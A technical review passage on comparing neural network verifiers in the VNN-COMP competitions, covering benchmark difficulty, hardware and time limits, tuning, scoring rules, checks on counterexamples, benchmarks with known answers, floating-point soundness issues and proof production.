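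| Traffic sign recognition | 45 | – | 36 | 0 |

A dash does not always mean that a benchmark is hard. Seven tools settled every Collins instance, and SobolBox, which mainly samples inputs, found all 17 counterexamples. SuperSimple's attack should have found at least some of them, so a technical problem probably caused its dash. Its total therefore probably understates what simple methods can do.

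MalBeWare is the closest to solved. SuperSimple settled one instance fewer than α,β-CROWN and one more than Vibecheck, which came second in the overall competition. Distribution shift is almost as close to solved. On CORA, SuperSimple nearly matched the best tools, but 28 instances remained unsettled with an average time limit of 30 seconds, so a longer limit might make the benchmark more informative. LinearizeNN is still hard for SuperSimple, but nine tools settled all of its instances and seven settled all of Collins, so neither benchmark separates the better tools any longer.

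Finding counterexamples is closer to solved than proving properties. On the 16 benchmarks where SuperSimple has results, it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,087 counterexamples and 1,607 proofs. More than half of the gap in counterexamples comes from SoundnessBench, whose proposers designed some counterexamples to be hard for PGD to find.

A nearly solved benchmark is a poor measure of progress. Brix and colleagues give the example of cifar2020, a benchmark from the first competition that the organisers kept as an unscored extra for two years. So few of its instances remained unsolved that it became "a very insensitive measure" of further improvement.

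Recent papers that use familiar problems also report small gaps between verifiers. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their verifier, BMiner, on 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, 300 of them on the Base, Wide and Deep networks from 2019. The better version of BMiner settled 385 problems and α,β-CROWN settled 371. The difference in running time was clearer, with an average reduction of 17% to 29% depending on the network. A third tool, Oliva, settled only 328 problems but found 44 counterexamples, compared with BMiner's 12, so a test set with more refutable problems could have produced a different ranking.

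Of the 209 regular instances that α,β-CROWN failed to settle in the 2026 competition, 205 were in seven benchmarks that concern norm balls around images: ViT, CIFAR100, CORA, TinyImageNet, Challenging Certified Training, traffic sign recognition and YOLO. On the 15 benchmarks with semantic, control, application or synthetic properties, it missed only four of 2,248 instances. Those properties are not necessarily easier in general, because their proposers mostly chose instances that current tools can handle, such as MetaRoom's tiny camera movements, whereas several image benchmarks deliberately leave out the easy cases. A researcher with a better method for camera movement or control would need harder instances to demonstrate the improvement.

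## Running and scoring a comparison of verifiers

Two researchers can run the same verifiers on the same instances and get different rankings, because rankings also depend on the computer, time limit, settings and scoring. At the first VNN-COMP, in 2020, each team used its own machines. Brix and colleagues report that these had between 4 and 40 processors and between 16 and 756 GB of memory, so the results were not comparable. The organisers called the event a "friendly competition" and named no winner. Since 2021 they have run all the tools themselves, and they have revised the rules several times.

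| Year | Rule |
|---|---|
| 2020 | teams use their own machines, no ranking |
| 2021 | cloud machines of equal price; 100-point penalty for a wrong answer; bonus points for the two fastest tools |
| 2022 | if tools disagree, the one that reports "sat" must supply a valid counterexample (in 2021 the majority decided) |
| after 2022 | the penalty rises to 150 points |
| 2025 | no more speed bonus |
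| 2026 | stricter checks on counterexamples |

### Equal price instead of equal hardware

Running every verifier on the same type of machine would favour some methods over others. Bound propagation on thousands of subproblems runs well on a graphics processor (GPU), while other methods mainly need many ordinary processor cores. The organisers therefore let each team choose a machine from a short list, all costing about the same to rent (around three dollars an hour in 2022).

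| Machine | Virtual processor cores | Memory | GPU | Tools in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB | 10 |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none | 3 |
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB | 0 |

The top eight tools in 2026 all used the g5 machine, but they may not all have needed its GPU. NNV, which came fifth, uses the GPU for only one of its methods.

Equal prices also leave a problem that König and colleagues describe. A verifier that needs only one core can work on many queries at once, while a GPU verifier usually occupies the whole GPU with a single query. Suppose a GPU verifier takes 10 seconds per query and a single-core verifier takes 300. On a 64-core machine, the single-core verifier could process 64 queries in 300 seconds, or 4.7 seconds per query, though in practice the runs would slow each other down somewhat. It would be cheaper for someone with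 thousands of queries. But the competition runs instances one after another, so the single-core verifier would solve no queries in a benchmark with a limit of 116 seconds.

A full comparison is expensive. The time limits of all the 2026 benchmarks add up to 147.5 hours, so a tool that used all of that time would cost about $440 to run at three dollars an hour. In 2026 the organisers published their evaluation platform, which lets developers rehearse the competition on their own servers. Researchers could also use it to rerun rival tools for a paper.

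### Time limits and start-up time

Any single time limit can favour one tool. If verifier A settles 80 instances within a minute and no more after that, while verifier B settles 60 within a minute and 90 within an hour, A wins with a one-minute limit and B with a one-hour limit. A *cactus plot* avoids relying on a single limit by showing how many instances each tool settled within every possible limit. The ranking changes where two curves cross. The competition reports include these plots.

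The time limit also affects how developers design their tools. In the competition, "unknown" and a timeout both earn zero points, so a tool should keep trying until its time runs out. Brix and colleagues point out that a practical user would often prefer a tool that recognises an instance it can't solve and moves on. They suggest one shared time limit for a whole benchmark, which would reward tools for moving on early.

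Verifiers also need time to start, for example to load software and access the GPU. The competition restarts the tool for every instance, so this time adds up. The organisers measure it by running each tool on trivial networks and taking the shortest time. In 2026 it ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. SafeNLP instances have a limit of 20 seconds, so without a correction ACT would have had about nine seconds left for verification.

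In 2021 the organisers subtracted each tool's start-up time from its running times before awarding the speed bonus. Brix and colleagues call the measurement of start-up time flawed and note that start-up can account for most of the running time on easy instances. Third place that year went to either ERAN or OVAL, depending on how the organisers measured start-up time and resolved contradictory answers. Since 2025 the measurement has affected only the time limits, so an error of a second matters only for instances that a tool solves just before the time limit.

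Someone checking 1,000 properties of one network would normally start the verifier once. A competition could imitate this with a batch mode that gives a tool many specifications together, but Ladner and colleagues still list this as an idea for a future competition.

### Tuning for each benchmark

Most verifiers have dozens of settings, which control how tightly to bound each neuron, what to split, how many subproblems to process at once, and so on. Competition teams may choose different settings for each benchmark, and in practice for each network. According to Brix and colleagues, many of the most successful tools contain several strategies whose performance depends heavily on the settings, and tuning lets teams show the best their tools can do.

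The rules limit how closely a team can tune its tool to the test. Kaulen and colleagues state that participants had to choose their settings before the final test sets became public, and many benchmarks generate fresh instances from a random seed. But the networks often stay the same. Brix and colleagues suggested generating new networks too, so that developers would have to automate the search for good settings.

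For a user, a competition result is therefore close to a best case, achieved by experts who had time to prepare. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition version separately and asks people to use the main version for anything other than reproducing the results. NeuralSAT's developers say they do no tuning. Their tool came fourth in 2026 and settled 2,637 regular instances, while α,β-CROWN settled 3,164. The two programs also use different methods, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of tuning. Measuring that would require running α,β-CROWN twice, once with its competition settings and once with its defaults.

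### Eight verifiers with their default settings

König and colleagues ran eight complete verifiers with default settings to see how they would perform for a practitioner who didn't tune them. They used 79 networks, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, and tested each network's local robustness around 100 images, with a limit of one hour per query. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

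One way to credit a verifier that settles few instances overall, but some that the others cannot, is to measure its *marginal contribution*, the number of instances that only it settles. This measure undervalues verifiers that are similar to each other. If A and B settle the same 80 instances and C settles 20 others, A and B both have a marginal contribution of zero, although losing both would leave 80 instances unsettled.

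The *Shapley value* corrects this. To compute it, verifiers are added to a set one at a time, and each gets credit for the instances that no verifier already in the set can settle. A verifier's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the example, A comes before B in half of the orders and gets 80, and it gets 0 in the other half, so its value is 40. B's value is also 40, and C's is 20.

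The table shows results for the five verifiers that ran on ordinary processors, tested on ReLU networks with ε = 0.012. Each dataset had 2,500 instances. "Unique share" is the verifier's share of the instances that only one of the five could settle.

| Verifier | MNIST settled | Shapley share | Unique share | CIFAR-10 settled | Shapley share | Unique share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 32% | 16% | 841 | 34% | 20% |
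| nnenum | 1,754 | 31% | 17% | 76 | 3% | 5% |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 16% | 19% | 400 | 12% | 0% |
| Neurify | 871 | 14% | 25% | 915 | 42% | 75% |
| BaBSB | 358 | 6% | 22% | 307 | 9% | 0% |
| All five together | 1,913 | | | 972 | | |

On MNIST, Neurify settled fewer than half as many instances as VeriNet but had the largest share of instances that no other verifier settled. The ranking also depended heavily on the dataset, with nnenum a close second on MNIST but last on CIFAR-10. König and colleagues conclude that no verifier dominates and that users should consider running several in parallel. They found the same pattern in the 2022 competition results, where nnenum and PeregriNN each settled many instances that the other missed.

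However, these five tools together settled only about 6% more instances than the best single verifier on either dataset, and used up to five times the processor time. A user who doesn't know in advance which verifier is best gains more from combining them, because nnenum alone would have been a very poor choice for the CIFAR-10 networks.

Using default settings also favors verifiers whose developers put more work into choosing good defaults. König and colleagues ran these five verifiers through a common interface called DNNV, and acknowledge that its version of VeriNet was behind the standalone one. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from how DNNV packages the verifiers.

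The three GPU verifiers together settled 2,308 of the MNIST instances and 2,364 of the CIFAR-10 instances, far more than the other five. But each had a whole GPU and no memory limit, while the others had one processor core and 3 GB of memory. On MNIST networks with tanh activations, VeriNet settled 556 of 600 instances on a single core, while the GPU verifiers that supported these networks together settled only 319.

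This study covers verifiers from 2022 or earlier, so it is a poor guide to which tool to install today. Its approach is still useful, and a new comparison could report both tuned and default results for every tool.

### A verifier written by a coding agent

The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, is a new tool by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI agent, in this case Claude Code, wrote it from their instructions. The work took two months and mostly used the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck finished with 2,278.6 points, just behind α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck in the regular track, compared with 58 for Nnenum, an older tool from the same group that came eleventh.

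This result shows that experts can now build a competitive verifier from published ideas in a couple of months, a job that used to take a research group years. It does not mean that a beginner with a coding agent could do the same, because Bak developed nnenum and has co-written every competition report since 2021. Most of Vibecheck's components are known techniques, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and adjustable linear bounds like those in α-CROWN. The team describes only its GPU-based branch and bound as "maybe new".

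Public benchmarks suit this way of working because the networks, specifications, scoring scripts and results of earlier tools are all online. An agent could change the program, run it, and keep the changes that settle more instances. Ladner and colleagues do not describe how the team used the benchmarks, but 23 of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track had already appeared in the 2025 competition. Human developers have always been able to tune their tools in the same way, but an agent can do it much faster, which could produce a verifier that does better on these networks than on others.

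The results on new benchmarks suggest that Vibecheck is not merely fitted to the old ones. It came second on Challenging Certified Training, the only new regular benchmark, and settled 187 of the 200 instances in the extended track's four new benchmarks. Teams knew the new benchmarks in advance, though, since they proposed and discussed benchmarks from April to June and submitted their tools in July.

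A stricter test would be to run the July 2026 version, unchanged, on networks that nobody had published before the deadline. If the organisers kept some networks secret until then, as Brix and colleagues' idea of randomly generated networks would allow, every team would take this test each year. Without such a test, users will learn less and less from a high score on familiar benchmarks about how a tool would handle their own networks.

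### From answers to points

Each correct answer earns 10 points and each wrong answer costs 150. The organisers then convert a tool's points on a benchmark into a score:

> score = 100 × the tool's points / the most points that any tool earned.

If a tool's points are negative, its score is zero. The scores for all the benchmarks add up to the final total.

The smallest regular benchmark, cersyve, has 12 instances. Three tools settled them all in 2026, so the highest raw total was 120 points. One correct answer earned 10 of those, or about 8.3 points on the final scale out of 100. SafeNLP has 1,080 instances, and two tools settled all of them, so one answer was worth about 0.09 points on the same scale.

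Mistakes are just as uneven. A tool with eleven right answers and one wrong one on cersyve gets

> 11 × 10 − 150 = −40,

which counts as zero. With one wrong answer and 1,079 right ones on safeNLP, it would have 10,640 of 10,800 points and a score of 98.5. The same mistake thus costs 100 points on one benchmark and 1.5 on the other.

Several tools lost points in this way in 2026:

| Tool and benchmark | Right | Wrong | Points | Score |
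|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum, cersyve | 3 | 1 | −120 | 0 |
| SobolBox, cGAN | 19 | 2 | −110 | 0 |
| ACT, ACAS Xu | 178 | 3 | 1,330 | 71.5 |
| Agate, ACAS Xu | 85 | 46 | −6,050 | 0 |

SobolBox received no points for its 19 correct answers on a benchmark where nnenum scored 5 points with one correct answer. SobolBox answers "unsat" when its search finds no violation, and its developer describes those answers as unsound, so a user who needs a guarantee can't rely on them. Agate had 254 correct proofs but finished with a total score of zero, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

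With a penalty of 150 points, a guess that is right with probability p earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 93.75%. With the old penalty of 100 points, 91% was enough. The zero floor makes the penalty a weaker deterrent, since a tool that already has negative points on a benchmark loses nothing by guessing again.

A tool's score also depends on how the other tools do. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 instances in Challenging Certified Training and got 100 points because no tool did better. NeuralSAT settled 20 and got 52.6 points, but it would have got 60.6 if α,β-CROWN had not taken part. The number of settled instances is a better measure of how much of a benchmark a tool can handle.

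Until the organisers dropped the speed bonus, a tool could settle every instance and still score below a faster one. Under the 2021 rules, the fastest tool on an instance got two extra points and the second fastest got one, with small differences counting as ties. If two tools both settled all 12 instances of a benchmark and one was always clearly faster, the faster tool would get 12 points per instance and the slower one 11. The slower tool would then score 91.7 for the benchmark, the same as a tool that misses one of the 12 instances under today's rules. Now both would score 100. The 2026 report still lists speed among the things the competition compares, but a faster tool gains only if a slower one runs out of time.

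### Comparing one year with another

The maximum total rises with the number of benchmarks, from 1,200 points in 2024 to 2,400 in 2026, so totals from different years are not comparable. Ranks are not much easier to compare. NeuralSAT came second of seven in 2025 and fourth of 13 in 2026, although the two competition reports list the same version of its code. If those entries are correct, its rank fell without any change to the tool. Between the two competitions, Vibecheck joined, PyRAT moved from a CPU-only machine to one with a GPU, the regular track grew by eight benchmarks, and the organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples.

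Running last year's tools on this year's benchmarks is an imperfect way to measure progress. Brix and colleagues explain that teams optimise some tools heavily for one year's benchmarks, so an old version may do badly on new ones because nobody tuned it for them. A fairer test would run old and new versions on the same machine, on networks that neither version was tuned for. The reports make this easier by listing the exact version of most tools.

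### Averages, copied results and unequal effort

Papers on new verifiers usually summarise running times as an average, which can mislead if it leaves out timeouts. Suppose verifier A settles 50 easy instances in 5 seconds each. Verifier B settles the same 50 just as quickly, plus 30 hard ones that take 200 seconds each. If each average covers only the instances the verifier settled, A's is 5 seconds and B's is 78 seconds, although B was no slower than A on any instance.

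The study by König and colleagues contains an extreme example. On MNIST networks with max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small patch, Marabou's reported average time was 57 seconds, but it settled only five of the 400 instances. The average excludes instances that no verifier in the comparison could settle, and Marabou was the only one that supported these networks, so the average covers only those five. If we count each of the other 395 instances as one hour, the average rises to 3,556 seconds. The reported average alone would make Marabou look fast, but König and colleagues state their rule and print the number of settled instances beside the average, so a careful reader can see what happened.

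Even an average runtime that includes timeouts depends on the time limit, because a run stopped after one hour counts as one hour even if the verifier would have needed a month. A cactus plot, or a table showing how many instances were settled within each of several time limits, is more informative.

Researchers sometimes save effort by copying a rival verifier's results from an earlier paper. A copied count of proofs is still a lower bound on what that verifier can prove, because a correct proof is valid on any computer. Running times and numbers of timeouts, however, depend on the machine, software version and time limit of the earlier experiment. If they are compared with new measurements, a new algorithm could get credit for an improvement that came from a faster GPU.

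Copied figures can also distort comparisons between training methods, because certified accuracy depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks in Challenging Certified Training, a better verifier could add up to 6.6 percentage points to certified accuracy by resolving the cases that timed out. If a paper evaluates its own networks with a new verifier but copies the figures for older networks, part of the reported gain may come from the verifier. An effect of this size would be within the range of gains that Le and Cao collected from papers on robust training.

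Unequal tuning is harder for a reader to detect. A researcher who tries 50 settings for a new training method and only the published setting for an older one gives the new method 50 chances to do well. Since certified robustness can vary a lot between random seeds, the best of 50 runs would probably beat a single run even if the two methods were equally good. Comparisons of verifiers have the same problem when developers tune their own tool for a benchmark and run the others with default settings. Both kinds of comparison become fair if every method gets the same amount of tuning and the researchers choose the settings on different images from those they use for the final results.

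### What a report should state

A reader can judge a comparison of verifiers, or repeat it, if the report gives:

- the exact version and settings of every tool, and how much tuning each one received
- the machine, including the number of cores, the memory and the GPU, and whether several queries ran at once
- the time limit per instance, and whether it includes start-up time
- the numbers of proofs, counterexamples, timeouts, errors and wrong answers for each benchmark, before any conversion into points
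- how the averages treat instances that a tool did not settle
- how many instances only one tool settled
- which results the researchers measured themselves and which they copied
- for certified training, the verifier and time limit behind each certified accuracy, and the number of random seeds

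## Checking that the answers are right

Anyone can check a "sat" answer, because the verifier has to supply a counterexample, a list of input values, and running the network on it once shows whether it breaks the property. When the verifier finds that none of infinitely many inputs breaks the property, it returns only the word "unsat", and checking that answer from outside usually means solving the whole problem again with another tool. A wrong "unsat" is also more dangerous than a wrong "sat", because it can lead an engineer to believe that a faulty network is safe.

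### What happens when tools disagree

In 2021 the competition settled disagreements between tools by majority vote, so a tool with a genuine counterexample could be outvoted by two tools with the same bug. Shared bugs are plausible because verifiers share code. SuperSimple, for example, calculates bounds with a library written by the α,β-CROWN team. Since 2022 a valid counterexample has decided the result, however many tools report a different one. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* still describes majority voting, but the 2025 and 2026 competition reports state the newer rule. The organisers ignore any output values in a tool's counterexample file and recompute them from the inputs.

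This rule cannot catch a false proof if nobody finds a counterexample. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from 2023, when the Marabou team reported proofs for every instance of the ViT benchmark and no tool could refute any of them. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used. In 2026, no tool refuted any of ACT's 200 proofs on ViT either. They may be correct, but the competition's rules provide no way to tell.

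### Two sets of results in 2025

While preparing the 2025 report, the organisers noticed that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that there would therefore be two sets of results. One accepts a counterexample only if it violates the specification with zero tolerance when the organisers rerun it, and the other allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

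Machines can disagree because they round. Most networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Near 10⁸, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, and the 1 disappears if the computer adds it first:

> (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ = 0, but 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) = 1.

Different processors may add up a neuron's inputs in different orders. The scores then usually differ only in their last digits, but this is enough to change the verdict on a counterexample that barely breaks the property.

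The table shows the regular-track results that Kaulen and colleagues published for both checks.

| Tool | Score, exact check | Score, 10⁻⁶ tolerance | Wrong answers, exact | Wrong answers, 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
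| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

All 382 of SobolBox's additional wrong answers came from safeNLP, the benchmark of reworded sentences, which has 1,080 instances. Under the exact check, SobolBox got credit for 795 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 647 counterexamples, so at least 362 instances earned points for both answers. Apparently a counterexample that failed the exact check still earned points for the tool that found it, but counted against a tool that reported a proof only when the check allowed a tolerance. The tolerance probably exposed errors that SobolBox had already made, since its "unsat" answers are not guaranteed to be correct.

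NNV lost fifth place to nnenum for a similar reason. It reported 190 proofs for the 200 instances of CIFAR100, while α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 instances had contradictory answers. With the tolerance, exactly 19 of NNV's proofs became errors, and its score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain why it had so many more proofs than any other tool. The false proofs had also lowered the other tools' scores, because every score was scaled relative to NNV's total. Without them, α,β-CROWN's score on CIFAR100 rose from 67.9 to 100.

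The tolerance exposed many incorrect proofs, but it can also penalise a correct one. For the small network from the first section, y = 1 − |x₁ − x₂|, with ε = 0.4999999, the lowest possible output is 0.0000002, so y > 0 holds everywhere in the ball. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the corner of the ball counts as a counterexample. This may have happened to PyRAT on MetaRoom, where the tolerance turned two of its 97 proofs into errors and reduced its score from 100 to 68.7. PyRAT's developers take particular care over rounding, but the published counts don't show whether those two proofs were correct.

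### Exact inputs in 2026

The 2026 rules now require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, but allow a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the output. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the input would enlarge the region being checked, so a true "unsat" could become "sat". The organisers compute the output on a CPU with a fixed version of the standard software for running ONNX files.

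| Input | Recomputed output | Tool that found it | Tools that reported a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside the region | breaks the property exactly | full points | penalty |
| inside the region | breaks it only within 10⁻⁴ | full points | no penalty |
| inside the region | does not break it | penalty | no penalty |
| outside the region | any | penalty | no penalty |

Under this rule, two contradictory answers can still both earn points, but a borderline counterexample can no longer cause a correct proof to be marked wrong. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference output is itself rounded and might differ on another machine.

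Rounding can put an input slightly outside its allowed box. If a specification gives 0.1 as an upper limit, the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.1000000015. If an attack pushes an input to the limit and saves it as a 32-bit number, the saved value is about 1.5 billionths outside the box.

NeuralSAT may have missed third place because of this. It had 86 penalised answers on safeNLP in 2026 and scored zero on the benchmark. In 2025 the same version of its code had no penalised answers there under either check, so the 2026 penalties were probably for counterexamples slightly outside the box. If the organisers had ignored those 86 answers, NeuralSAT would have scored 89.2 on safeNLP and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT.

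The published totals of incorrect results combine invalid counterexamples with false proofs. Agate's 955 incorrect results in 2026, by far the most, probably came mainly from a bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Even a single false proof is worse than this bug, which a user would notice by replaying one of the counterexamples.

### Logic puzzles written as networks

Organisers can catch false proofs without relying on rival tools if they know the answers in advance. The SAT ReLU benchmark, proposed by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, is built from 100 random logic formulas with known answers. Each formula has between 2 and 100 true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Half of the formulas are satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values makes every clause true.

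The networks have one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a single hidden layer with one neuron per clause and two per variable. The following encoding fits that description. For the clause "a or b or not c", the neuron computes

> relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = relu(c − a − b).

The neuron for this clause is 1 if the clause is false (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1) and 0 for the other seven combinations. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons, so it is 1 only if every clause is true.

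A verifier works with ranges of inputs, though, and could set every variable to 0.5. That would satisfy every clause of every formula, including contradictory ones. The second output, y₂, rules this out by adding up

> relu(x) − relu(2x − 1)

for each variable x. The expression is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The query looks for an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, and such an input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

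Three tools solved all 100 instances correctly in 2025, and four did in 2026. SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers in 2025, both with and without the tolerance. This is as expected, because a false clause changes y₁ by a whole unit, not by a millionth. In 2026 SobolBox no longer answered "unsat" on problems of this type. It found 49 of the 50 counterexamples and gave no wrong answers.

### Counterexamples hidden on purpose

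SAT ReLU networks look nothing like trained classifiers, so they leave much of a verifier's code untested. Zhou and colleagues instead trained networks to contain errors at known places. Their method has three steps:

1. They generate random inputs with random labels. For half of them, they also pick a nearby point inside the norm ball and a wrong label for it.
2. They train the network to give the wrong label at that point, but only by a small margin, because a large margin makes the error easier to find.
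3. At the same time, they attack the network repeatedly and train it to resist, so that the rest of the ball looks robust.

Most verifiers start with a quick attack. If the attack misses the planted error, the tool has to attempt a proof, and any proof it reports is false. The other half of the inputs have no planted error, so developers cannot assume every instance is "sat". Zhou and colleagues planted 206 counterexamples in 26 networks and found bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The group includes a leader of the α,β-CROWN team.

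In the 2025 competition, SoundnessBench had 50 instances, all with counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA 18, and all 30 were false. Under the exact check, these false proofs still earned points, and NeuralSAT scored 84 and CORA 36. With the tolerance, both scored zero. The organisers knew the correct answer to every instance, but the scoring did not use it. In both the 2025 and 2026 reports, the organisers say they will explore using known answers in future.

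The 2026 version has 60 instances. The specification evidently holds in some of them, because five tools each earned points for exactly 14 proofs. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found 45 counterexamples but had one penalised answer. NeuralSAT had eight. CORA, which had reported 18 false proofs the year before, had no penalised answers but also found no counterexamples.

### Properties that hold by construction

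Planted errors test whether a verifier reports false proofs. They don't test whether it can find a difficult true one. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* presents VeriStress-GT, a program that generates networks for which a short mathematical argument shows that the property holds. One of its designs begins with a layer that computes, for each input x,

> t + relu(α − x) + relu(x − β).

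If x stays between α and β, both ReLUs are zero and the result is always t. The layer maps the whole ball to a single point, so the tester can make the network after it as large and complicated as they like without changing the answer.

Another design uses two neurons that receive the same value s but add different constants, such as relu(s + 0.5) − relu(s). The difference can never be negative, but if s runs from −1 to 1 and a verifier bounds each neuron separately, it gets a lower limit of −1. With many such pairs, the error adds up until the verifier has to use a better method or stop without an answer.

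The paper tested five leading verifiers and reports several problems with numerical tolerances, as well as a programming error in popular tools. One of the designs is well suited to exposing tolerance problems because it calculates the exact radius at which the label first changes and sets ε just below it, so a tool with a small error tolerance can easily cross that radius. However, the known answer is less independent in this design than in the others because it comes from mixed-integer programming, which some verifiers also use. A rounding error in that solver could make the answer wrong.

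Tests with known answers can reveal a bug but can't show that there are none. ACT's developers use a complementary method that needs no known answers, in which their tool runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether every value falls within the bounds it has computed. A value outside the bounds proves that they are wrong, but the method can miss a bug if no sample produces such a value.

### Exact arithmetic and the deployed network

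Even a verifier without programming errors usually proves properties of a network computed in exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds after almost every operation. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard searched systematically and found inputs that a network misclassified because of this difference, even though a complete verifier had declared it robust there.

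The same year, Zombori and colleagues went further in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* by designing networks whose real robustness was completely different from what the verifier calculated. The sum with 10⁸ shows how this is possible. A neuron that should output 1 in exact arithmetic outputs 0 on a computer that adds in the wrong order, so it can work as a hidden switch that changes the network's behaviour. As a simple defence, Zombori and colleagues suggested changing the weights by tiny random amounts before verification, since such a switch depends on very precise values.

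A verifier can account for its own rounding by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound in this sense on ordinary processors. But Szász and colleagues argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that this is not enough, because these limits are certain to contain the exact output but may not contain the rounded output that the deployed network produces. They built networks that detect features of the machine running them, such as the order of additions, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Guaranteeing the output for all possible orders of operations would take far more computation.

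These attacks need someone who is trying to deceive the verifier, or at least searching hard for a borderline case. In a normally trained network, rounding errors are usually much smaller than the differences between scores. An engineer can add some protection by requiring y > 0.001 instead of y > 0, provided that 0.001 is well above the rounding error. This margin protects against accidents but not against a supplier who has hidden a switch in the network. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users specify the kind of number in a query, but a tool still has to reason about that kind correctly.

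A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs in the product. In *NeuroCodeBench*, Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023) translated networks into C and collected 607 properties of the code. For 16 networks with a single input, they found the correct answers by running each network on every 32-bit number between −2 and 3, about 2.1 billion values. Two inputs would have given more than 10¹⁸ combinations. They then ran six leading verifiers for ordinary software, with a limit of 15 minutes per property. None of these tools could replace a network verifier in 2023. All six gave many wrong answers, probably because they did not fully support C's mathematical functions, and they often ran out of time on the larger networks.

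### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could also supply evidence for "unsat" answers. The first section's proof for the small network at ε = 0.3, where both inputs lie between 0.2 and 0.8, split the ball into two cases. In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, a counterexample would have to meet three conditions:

> x₁ ≤ 0.8, x₂ ≥ 0.2, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1.

The first two together give x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.6, which contradicts the third. The other case works the same way. A written proof therefore only has to list the cases and, for each one, the numbers to multiply the conditions by before adding them up (here always 1). A separate program can confirm that the cases cover the whole ball and that each sum is a contradiction. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases or found the numbers, so the program can be much shorter than the verifier, and it can use exact fractions.

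*Farkas' lemma* guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear conditions contradict each other. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) used this lemma in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* to make Marabou produce such proofs. Proof production succeeded in almost every case on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks and added little to the running time.

Long searches are a bigger problem, because the proof needs an entry for every case. To verify the drone with incomplete measurements, α,β-CROWN examined 2.7 billion subproblems. Even at 100 bytes per subproblem, a complete record would take up 270 gigabytes, and the checker would have to read all of it. Each step is also slower with exact fractions than with the rounded arithmetic of a graphics processor. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) suggests shortening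 proofs by proving the property for a smaller, simplified network and then proving separately that the result carries over to the original.

The competition does not yet require proofs of this kind, though Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal. The leading tools would need substantial changes because they rely on fast, rounded calculations on graphics processors. They also use several methods, whose results would all have to fit into one proof format. But a requirement would have immediately settled the question about ACT's 200 ViT proofs.

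A checked proof would still apply only to the network and query that the checker had read. If the checker used exact arithmetic, the proof would not cover rounding in the deployed network. The checker also has to interpret the ONNX file, whose format has no formal definition. And if somebody had negated the property incorrectly, the checker would still accept a valid proof of the incorrect version.
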